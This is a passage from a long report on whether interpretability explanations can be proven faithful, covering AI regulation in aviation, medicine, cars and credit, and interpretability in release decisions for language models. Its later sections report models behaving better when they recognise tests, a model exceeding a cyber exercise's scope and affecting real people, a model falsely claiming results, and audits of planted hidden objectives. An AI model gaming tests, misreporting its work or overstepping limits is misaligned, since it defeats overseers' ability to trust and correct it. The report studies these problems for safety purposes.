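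All three methods still prove that an explanation is sufficient, but with less certainty that it is minimal. This is the right choice for safety, since an explanation with unnecessary pixels is still sufficient. But FAVEX's explanations for photographs contain 72% of the pixels, so a reader learns little from them about why the network produced its answer.

Certified circuits are no easier to obtain, because the search for them also needs a verifier at each step.

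### How far away deployed models are

ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, not many more than the largest network in the table. The bigger problem is its input, which has 50,176 pixels instead of 1,024. With one query per pixel and a limit of 60 seconds each, a single explanation could take 35 days. Treating patches of pixels as features would require fewer queries, but the explanation would be coarser and the verifier would have to let a whole patch vary each time.

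Proofs are much further from reaching language models. The larger Pythia models in the circuit studies described earlier have 1.4 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest network tested with FAVEX. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 10,000 times as many. These language models also use attention, whereas De Palma and colleagues tested only ReLU networks without it. They expect that the discreteness of language may also require substantial changes to the method.

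Bassan and colleagues explained a small classifier's outputs on medical sentences in less than a second per sentence. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers and let those numbers vary slightly. The proof covers every list within that range, but many of these lists may not correspond to any sentence, and a reworded sentence may fall outside the range.

None of the networks in the table is a production model, and many are less accurate than a buyer would accept. For example, Bassan et al. and Boumazouza et al. used road-sign networks that classified only 85% to 90% of test images correctly.

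Other kinds of guarantee already apply to production models. For a model it sells today, a company could use Integrated Gradients, which satisfies a set of axioms, or estimate a stability rate. Neither would prove that an explanation holds for every input in a region.

### Ways around the limit

A weaker claim can be much easier to establish. *Unifying Formal Explanations* studies sets of features that usually fix the prediction across a whole dataset. A set's score is the probability that the model gives the same output for a randomly chosen record and a second one randomly chosen from those with the same values on those features. Computing this requires running the model only once per record, so a program can find a minimal set in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. For a single prediction, by contrast, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within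 any fixed factor of the smallest size unless P = NP.

Holding another feature fixed never lowers the average score, so removing features one at a time works. But holding a feature fixed can lower the score for a single prediction. For example, the alarm is silent when only x₁ is on. If all three signals vary at random, it is silent with probability 5/8, but if x₁ is held on, the probability falls to 1/4. Averaged over all eight inputs, holding x₁ at its value in each input raises the score from 0.53 to 0.81.

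However, the result describes only the records in the dataset and may be trivial even for them. If every applicant has a different account number, the account number alone counts as a perfect explanation of every decision.

Smaller regions also save time. When Bassan and colleagues reduced the radius for digits from 0.012 to 0.007, the average time fell from 110 seconds to 53 and the explanations shrank from 219 pixels to 59. But a region can be too small to contain anything of practical interest. Cameras usually store brightness in 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.001 in the table is about a quarter of one level, so the region contains no other photograph stored that way.

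Developers can also train a network so that a verifier's bounds stay tight, as they did for the large network explained with FAVEX. This seems the most promising option for new perception systems, but it doesn't help with existing networks. It also may not be enough for harder tasks. Boumazouza and colleagues cite earlier work in which even robustly trained classifiers of ordinary photographs had provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

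Networks can be trained to supply their own short sufficient explanations, as in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025). Training alone doesn't prove that such an explanation is sufficient. A verifier would still have to check it, but that takes one query instead of one per feature.

The last option is to prove properties of only a small component that is critical to safety. Bassan and colleagues explained the outputs of a network for the aircraft-taxiing task in 36 seconds on average, while Wu and colleagues had reported almost two and a half hours for a network of the same design. Thirty-six seconds is fast enough for an engineer investigating an incident, but not for a pilot who needs the explanation while taxiing.

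A proof about one component doesn't cover the rest of the system. If the alarm got its gas signals from a large network that processes camera images, a proof about the alarm wouldn't guarantee that the network detects gas. Engineers can avoid this dependence by giving the small component its own sensors and the ability to shut down the plant regardless of the large network's output.

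## Which uses in medicine, transport and credit need a guarantee

Proving that an explanation is correct takes so much computing time that developers have to choose which explanations to prove. The choice should depend on how people use the explanations. An engineer looking for faults may waste an afternoon on a misleading heatmap, but a radiologist who trusts it may send a sick patient home.

### Four jobs and the cost of a false explanation

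| Job | Example | If the explanation is false | Guarantee needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety barrier during operation | A monitor hands control to the pilot when a network responds to something other than the runway markings | The monitor stays silent and nobody has time to notice | Yes |
| Evidence in a safety case | A manufacturer argues that its X-ray classifier ignores the hospital's labels | Every copy of the product goes into use with the fault | Yes, unless independent evidence supports the same claim |
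| Reason owed to a person | A lender tells a refused applicant which facts counted | The applicant fixes the wrong thing or misses a case of discrimination | Yes, though nobody is injured |
| Debugging aid | An engineer looks for shortcuts that a network has learned | The engineer tests a wrong idea and drops it | No |

The danger depends on how much harm a wrong action can do and on whether anything checks the explanation first. A rough formula for the second part is

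share that mislead someone = share that are false × share of the false ones that nobody catches.

Suppose half of a debugging tool's explanations are false, but follow-up experiments catch 95% of the false ones. Then 2.5% of its explanations mislead someone. A monitor that is wrong 5% of the time misleads people twice as often if no later check catches its errors, even though it has a tenth of the tool's error rate.

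Safety barriers therefore need a guarantee most. A heatmap on a radiologist's screen is a safety barrier if the hospital relies on the radiologist to use it to catch the model's errors. Evidence in a safety case comes next. More people have time to check it, but a mistake in it affects every copy of the system.

An explanation can also end up serving a new purpose without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer who looks at 200 heatmaps, sees no shortcut and moves on does not need a guarantee. But if the company then relies on those heatmaps to write "the network uses no shortcuts" in its safety case, it needs an exhaustive search, because it is claiming that shortcuts are absent.

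### Aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published a concept paper with 19 objectives for explainability. According to the paper, engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need to understand the model itself, while pilots and air traffic controllers need to know how the system reached a particular result.

The need for operational explanations depends on how the work is shared between the person and the system:

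| Level | Example | Explanation for the user during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Better detection of nearby aircraft on a cockpit display | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Needed, so that the crew can judge the suggestion |
| 2A and 2B | A landing assistant, or a virtual co-pilot | Needed, so that the crew can work with the system |
| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Needed, so that the person can override the system |
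| 3B | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

Engineers and investigators need explanations at all of these levels. The table also shows that explanations cannot serve as safety barriers in the most autonomous systems, because nobody is on duty to read them. EASA notes that even with a crew present, a real-time explanation does not help in a time-critical situation.

One objective, EXP-17, concerns faithfulness directly. Under it, the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests ways to comply with each of the six objectives before it, which deal with matters such as clarity, detail and timing, but suggests none for EXP-17. An applicant could offer a formal proof, a sampling test or just a plausible argument.

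EASA's objectives for engineers have a similar gap. Explanations are expected to support several goals, including the absence of unintended behaviours, but the example methods include saliency maps and local approximations, which cannot establish that anything is absent. EASA describes these examples as illustrative and expects to add objectives as research matures. It also makes explainability depend on "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developer handled the data, training and testing properly, so it relies mainly on testing and process.

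The same paper is stricter about surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations. If a surrogate completely replaces the simulation, its accuracy should match the simulation's credibility, or the developer has to compensate for the difference. LIME's explanations also approximate a more complicated model, and applying the same rule to them would make the validity objective more concrete.

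None of this is binding yet. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the specifications classify systems by their authority and effect on safety, and that the framework covers explainability. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a draft of the next concept paper, which adds advanced automation, and accepted comments on it until August 12.

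### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer should submit for a device that uses AI. It is a draft, and its recommendations aren't binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

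DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, highlights the draft's emphasis on transparency and explainability, and on making the device's architecture and logic clear to people other than its end users. Most of the draft's recommendations, however, are about explaining the device rather than each output. It recommends labelling that covers what the output means, how to use it, which data the developer trained the model on and how well the model performed. It also recommends a public summary that names the type of model and its limitations. A manufacturer can supply all of this without an interpretability method.

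Heatmaps appear in a list of display options that users can turn on or off. The manufacturer should describe how such options could affect users' decisions. This is useful to ask for, but a heatmap's effect on decisions is separate from its faithfulness to the model. An accurate heatmap can still distract a doctor, and a false one may do no harm if doctors ignore it.

The evidence the FDA accepts comes from testing rather than mathematical proof. Manufacturers should compare the training data with the test data and the inputs they expect in use, and a monitoring plan can cover changes in patients or equipment. These steps address the failure of the COVID-19 networks on outside images more directly than a certified heatmap would.

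The draft also recommends a "model card", a short standard summary of a device, and says research has shown that it can increase trust and understanding. Greater trust is good only if it is warranted. A guarantee could help by showing which claims on the card are backed by proofs or test results.

### Road vehicles and machinery

*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in 2024, is a voluntary international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it build an assurance argument, a form of safety case, to show that the AI's part in the vehicle is safe enough. An explanation can be evidence in that argument, alongside data on training, tests and performance on the road.

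Type approval is the legal permission to sell a vehicle. In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the system's design and safety concept, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. The vehicle does not have to explain each manoeuvre, and no rule requires proof that an explanation is faithful.

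The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show through driving alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this target, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand vehicles running day and night more than three years. Manufacturers therefore have to combine driving with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and arguments about the design. Since nobody can test every situation, a proved statement about how the perception network works could strengthen this evidence.

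*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imaginary forklift truck whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. There is no warning to explain the failure and no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

In this case, the recorded data matters more than the explanation. If the truck had stored its camera images, investigators could rerun the network on them, changing one thing at a time to find what makes it miss the person. Their explanation wouldn't need a guarantee, because they could test it. EASA already has a similar objective for aircraft, which is that recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident.

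### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output.

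Neither article requires proof that an interpretation tool is faithful, but the word "correctly" in Article 14 does set a standard. An overseer given a false heatmap can't interpret the output correctly, so a provider who supplies one as the means of oversight has arguably not met the duty. The usual evidence of compliance would be technical documentation, instructions and tests.

Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision on an AI system whose use the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and the decision significantly harms their interests. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. If an ordinary diagnostic device misreads a patient's scan, the patient would generally not have this right, since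 such devices count as high-risk because they are regulated products, not because the Act lists their use.

The Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 13 and 14 already did not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take their requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into a similar position, as Ståhl and Romani explain, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules.

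### Credit

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders that turn down a loan application to give the specific, principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

The commentary even describes how to pick the reasons from a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is a feature attribution with a choice of two baselines:

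| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Debts | 10 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 7 |

In this invented example, the main reason is a short credit history when the baseline is all applicants, but income when it is only those who narrowly passed. Both answers are accurate and the commentary accepts either method, but the two reasons would lead the applicant to work on different things.

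Anyone can check the subtraction in a points system. A complicated model needs an attribution method, and the lender has to show that the method's output describes the model. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a model's complexity is no excuse for vague reasons, and that lenders who use after-the-fact approximations must be able to validate their accuracy. The circular was only guidance, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give specific reasons.

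*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that data protection law in both the EU and the UK gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a contrastive explanation.

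Proof is also more practical in credit than in most other fields. Credit models usually take a few dozen inputs from a table, and logic solvers have already produced explanations proved correct for every distinct record in such datasets. A lender can also use a readable model, which makes the reasons for a decision simple to calculate. The lender still has to choose a baseline, and the ranking of reasons may change after retraining if two factors are strongly correlated, but the lender can make sure that each reason is true of the model that made the decision.

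| Rules | Do they demand an explanation? | Must someone prove it faithful? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Yes, for engineers at every level and for users at most levels | It should be valid, but no method is given | Learning assurance, monitoring, recorded data |
| FDA's draft guidance | Of the device, not of each output | No | Performance tests, labelling, monitoring |
| EU vehicle approval | Of the design, not of each manoeuvre | No | Safety concept, audits, tests |
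| AI Act | Enough to interpret outputs, plus reasons for some affected people | No | Technical documentation, instructions |
| US credit rules | Yes, the principal reasons | They must be accurate, but the lender files no proof | The lender's method and records |

The demand for truthful explanations is clearest for loans, because credit law protects the explanation itself. In medicine and transport, regulators mainly want the system to perform safely, and an explanation is one possible way to achieve that.

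### A network that follows the centreline

TaxiNet, the network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, is small enough for formal proofs. Its task is also close to visual landing, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists among the uses for AI in aircraft.

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to use the network to help steer. Its safety case might claim that the estimate depends on the runway markings and not on shadows or patches of grass. Let x be a camera image, S the pixels that show the markings and f(x) the estimated distance in metres. The claim is that

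|f(z) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every image z that matches x on S and differs from it by at most ε at each other pixel. A verifier of the kind VeriX uses can check this. If engineers choose S in advance, each image takes a single query instead of one per pixel. If the claim fails, the verifier may return a counterexample in which something away from the markings moved the estimate by more than δ, and that would be worth investigating.

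The result becomes more useful if the manufacturer also measures the aircraft's true distance y when it takes the picture. Changes to the background don't move the aircraft, so y stays the same and

|f(z) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + δ.

If the network is wrong by 0.5 metres on the original image and δ is 0.3 metres, the proof guarantees that it is wrong by at most 0.8 metres on every image in the region, so one measurement bounds the error on a very large number of images.

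But the camera will almost never record an image that lies in a region the manufacturer has checked. Rain, glare or worn paint also change the markings, which the proof holds fixed, so the manufacturer would have to treat the checked images as a sample. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would again take about three million randomly chosen images without a failure.

Bassan and colleagues needed 36 seconds to compute a whole explanation. At that speed, three million checks would take 3.4 years on one computer or 30 hours on a thousand. Computing time is therefore a smaller problem than collecting three million images that represent every airport, season and dirty lens, and measuring the true position for each image.

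Even that rate may not be low enough. At ten images per second, ten minutes of taxiing produces 6,000 images. If failures were independent, about 0.6% of these journeys would include at least one failure. One bad estimate might do no harm if the steering system averages several estimates, but a real cause of failure, such as glare, would probably affect many images in a row.

A manufacturer who wants to cite a circuit as evidence should have it verified, because most of the TaxiNet circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling failed verification.

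The proofs are useful in the safety case, but they don't provide a barrier during operation. A better barrier, and one that doesn't require explaining the network, would be to estimate the aircraft's position a second time from different sensors and stop the aircraft when the two estimates disagree.

### A classifier for chest X-rays

One claim worth certifying for a chest X-ray classifier is that laterality markers, which the COVID-19 networks wrongly relied on, can't change the result. Proving this for a full-size network would be difficult, but the developer can build the system so that the claim is true.

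Let L be the part of the image where markers can appear, and let M(x) be the X-ray x with that part painted a uniform grey. The system then runs the network f on M(x) instead of x. If two X-rays x and x′ differ only inside L, then M(x) = M(x′), and so

f(M(x)) = f(M(x′)).

This holds for every X-ray and for a network of any size, as long as markers appear only inside L. The developer would have to measure accuracy again, because the grey area could hide part of a lung or cause the network to make errors.

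If markers can appear anywhere, the developer can instead get a statistical certificate by taking a random sample of 300 X-rays and swapping their markers for ones from another hospital. If none of the results changes, the developer can be 95% confident that such swaps would change the result for fewer than 1% of X-rays from the same source.

Either method deals only with a shortcut that someone already suspects. The network might also respond to the image border, the patient's position or the type of machine. Showing that it uses no shortcuts would require a complete list of things that aren't medical evidence, and nobody has one. Tests at outside hospitals can reveal that something is wrong even if nobody knows what.

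A radiologist instead needs to know that the model is right about the patient on the screen, which no guarantee about an explanation can establish. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, heatmaps usually looked as sensible for false alarms as for correct ones, and a certificate would not change that.

The manufacturer of such a classifier should therefore focus on a guarantee for the markers and on tests at outside hospitals. It has little reason to certify the heatmap, and good reason not to display it until a study shows that doctors make better decisions with it.

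### Whether regulators should require guarantees now

The argument for requiring guarantees is that explanations without them often give false assurance. Most of the Anchors rules that Ignatiev and colleagues checked had counterexamples, and a regulator can't tell whether such a rule, or a heatmap, is correct just by looking at it. Unless the law requires a check, competition gives companies little reason to pay for one.

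Voluntary standards may not fill the gap. ISO/IEC (2025) has issued a technical specification on objectives and approaches for explainability, which regulators can refer to. But Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

But a strict rule could keep useful systems away from people who need them. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 responses with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for stricter rules, and its letter concerns regulation in general. Still, if an opaque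 model would save lives, delaying it would harm patients.

Requiring proof could also create false assurance. Companies would have a reason to choose claims that are easy to prove. A proof that covers changes of a quarter of one brightness level is mathematically valid but does not cover fog. Official approval of that proof might reassure people more than an honest statement that no guarantee exists.

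A rule can meet both concerns by requiring a guarantee only when a company uses an explanation as a safety barrier or as the main support for a claim in its safety case. The company would have to state the claim, the range of inputs it covers, its assumptions and the probability that it holds, and show that the range includes the conditions of use. A company that can't do this could still sell the system if it showed that the system is safe in another way, such as through outside tests, limits on use or an independent shutdown.

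The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging a generative AI device's risk by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output matters. Regulators could decide how strict to be about an explanation in a similar way, by considering how independently people act on it and how much it matters if it is false.

One objection to the rule is that companies might remove explanations from their products to avoid the paperwork. The rule should exempt debugging so that it doesn't also discourage engineers from using explanations to find faults. Removing explanations shown to users may be right when the company has no evidence that they are true or helpful.

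Credit regulators could immediately require lenders to check each stated reason against the model, because the tools exist and the models are small. A blanket requirement would be premature for perception networks in aircraft and cars. It would be more practical for EASA to specify what evidence would satisfy its objective on validity, starting with a sampling test for large networks and a proof for components as small as TaxiNet.

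## Whether release decisions for general-purpose AI can rest on interpretability

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model should do, as a bank can for its credit model, because the language model may draft a contract, answer a medical question and operate a computer on the same day. Its developer therefore wants to know its general tendencies before releasing it. Some developers look inside the model for signs that it pursues undisclosed goals, recognises when someone is testing it, or tends towards dangerous actions. If they find nothing and treat that as a reason to release the model, any fault their tools missed (a false negative) reaches every user.

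### Why good behaviour in tests may not be enough

A developer can test how a model behaves, but the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick check that put two of Anthropic's models in a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, in this case by taking a shortcut instead of doing its task properly. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with one extra sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

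| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result is tentative because it covers one sentence in one environment. But a developer who ran only obvious tests of this kind on Fable 5.2 would have seen the 7% and not the 34%.

The same doubt arises in a more serious case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an exercise in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*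 (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Under either explanation, the models would behave well in a recognisable test, so more tests of that kind can't settle the disagreement, but evidence from inside the model might.

Other developers face the same problem. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the testing company Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any model it had examined before. Apollo also found that the model named Apollo in its written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn argues that developers should expect such awareness by default. In one experiment, his team removed every training example that showed awareness of a test, but the awareness still rose during a short training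 run.

### Amodei's case for a "brain scan"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for looking inside models in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Testers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, only by trial and error, and some may exist even if testers find none. Amodei argued that researchers who could see how a model works might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Better understanding could also allow AI to be used in safety-critical settings where it isn't used today because developers can't fully set the limits of its behaviour.

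EDRM's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI* (2025) quotes the long-run aim of Amodei's essay, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. A developer would scan a model, treat the problems found and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. The high probability is the most demanding part of the proposal because someone has to measure it.

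### What Anthropic has found inside its models

Developers describe their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes an inspection of the model's activations. It had three steps:

1. Anthropic collected transcripts that its behaviour monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model.
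2. An investigator, itself a version of Claude, read them with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English phrases. It looked for places where those phrases differed from what the model had written or went beyond its visible behaviour.
3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

Anthropic lists ten patterns. In one, the activations suggested that the model regarded its environment as fake and an unauthorised action as a test, and it took the action anyway. In another, the model seemed to have decided on a harmful action before writing out its reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with the developer's intentions.

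In one chat with no means of running code, the model wrote two computer opponents for a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The autoencoder's phrases described this result as invented. A careful reader could have caught the false report without the tool, since the model couldn't have run anything. The tool adds evidence that the model was not just confused, but only if its phrases describe the activations correctly, which Šekrst and Geld warned against assuming.

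The other example is harder to check from outside. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the phrases described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. If the phrases are accurate, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of what the model would do with a real user.

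Anthropic examined a wider set of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

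An intervention can supply the missing number. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more often in tests. A similar intervention on a later model had little effect. The Sonnet 4.5 work influenced Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites it as a case in which simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations, worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic continued such experiments in 2026, and Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar study of Claude Mythos Preview.

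### How much the findings counted

Interpretability has so far played a small part in Anthropic's published case for release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety case. One of its main claims is that the model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four separate arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Inspecting activations is one part of the alignment assessment.

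For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the assessment to be somewhat weaker evidence than before because staff had used the new model for less time. This didn't significantly change its confidence, since the other arguments still applied. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The rating had been very low until August, when Anthropic raised it because of incidents in cybersecurity tests that its internal evaluations had not caught. The published change in the rating therefore came from observed behaviour, not from interpretability findings.

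Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment by hiding its intentions or capabilities, and that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. The *Risk Report* lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. A further limit is that the inspection of Mythos 5.1 used activations only from an early version of the model, not the final version that Anthropic released, and further training can change what a model does.

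Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model remains low, but calls such marginal judgements "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, and people then judge the level of risk without a rule for deriving it from the data. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but a guarantee would need a more explicit method.

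### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous flaw, and an interpretability tool finds no sign of it. How far this should reassure the developer depends on the tool's miss rate, the share of flawed models in which it finds nothing. If p is the chance before the inspection, m is the miss rate, and the tool never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

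chance of a flaw after a clean result = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p).

If 100 of 1,000 such models have the flaw, a tool that misses 30% of flaws gives a clean result for 30 flawed models and all 900 sound ones, so 30 of the 930 clean results are wrong, or 3.2%. With a tool that misses 3%, only 3 of 903 clean results are wrong, or 0.3%. If nobody knows the miss rate, the share of wrong clean results could be anywhere between 0% and 10%, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is sound.

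The result also depends on the starting figure, which people disagree about. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% would still put the probability at 23% after a clean result from the tool that misses 30% of cases.

Showing that an interpretability tool rarely misses flaws requires testing it on many flawed models. If the tool finds the flaw in all of nine randomly chosen models, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 30%. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than about 3%, it has to find the flaw in all of 99 models. The test models also have to resemble the one the developer wants to release, because a tool that finds a crude flaw in a small model may miss a subtler one in a larger model.

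The procedure also relies on people to judge what the tool finds. The inspection of Mythos 5.1 found worrying patterns, and reviewers then judged that none was significant. The relevant miss rate therefore includes the chance that reviewers dismiss a real sign the tool has found.

The choice of transcripts to inspect also matters. Suppose that behaviour monitoring and an interpretability tool each miss 30% of flawed models, independently of each other. If the developer acts when either finds a problem, together they miss only 9%, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.0%. If the tool is used only on transcripts that monitoring has flagged, and the developer acts only when both find a problem, together they miss 51%, and the chance falls only to 5.4%. The inspection of flagged transcripts from Mythos 5.1 could help explain known bad behaviour, but it wasn't designed to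 find flaws that left no trace in behaviour. The wider review for Mythos 5.2 is better suited to finding such flaws.

A usable guarantee would have to specify all of this. For example, it might state with 95% confidence that the full procedure, including human review, misses at most 3% of models with a named type of flaw, among models of a stated size and kind of training. None of the assessments described above includes such a figure.

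### Audits with planted flaws

Researchers can measure a miss rate by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model then exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

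Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

This is encouraging for developers, who always have the kind of access that the successful teams had. But the experiment doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because those teams could also search the training data, which contained the invented documents about reward models. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such documents. Even if we treat the teams as a random sample, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to 75%. At that rate, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 7.7%.

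Automated auditors can repeat the exercise more often. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same flawed model to an AI agent that could talk to it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If audits in general missed hidden aims at the corresponding rates of 87% and 58%, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% chance of a hidden aim to 8.8% and 6.1% respectively.

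*AuditBench* (2026) covers a wider range of flaws, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an automated auditor, but the auditor did best with tools that generate varied prompts and analyse the answers. Flaws planted by training on invented documents were easier to find than those planted by training on examples of the behaviour. A miss rate measured on one kind of planted flaw therefore may not hold for another kind, and is even less likely to hold for flaws that nobody planted.

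Real incidents provide a rarer way to check how much a search misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search covered text rather than activations, but the same statistics apply. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with missing up to 53% of all such incidents, and the searchers already knew about these four. The larger search is reassuring mainly because it covered so much more material.

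A developer could run a planted-flaw audit as part of each release. One group would make many altered copies of the new model, some with a flaw and some without, and a second group would assess them without knowing which had flaws. Training an altered copy costs far less than training the original, though making 99 flawed copies of a very large model would still be expensive. With sound copies included, the developer could also measure false alarms, which the calculations above left out.

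### A useful layer or a quantitative guarantee

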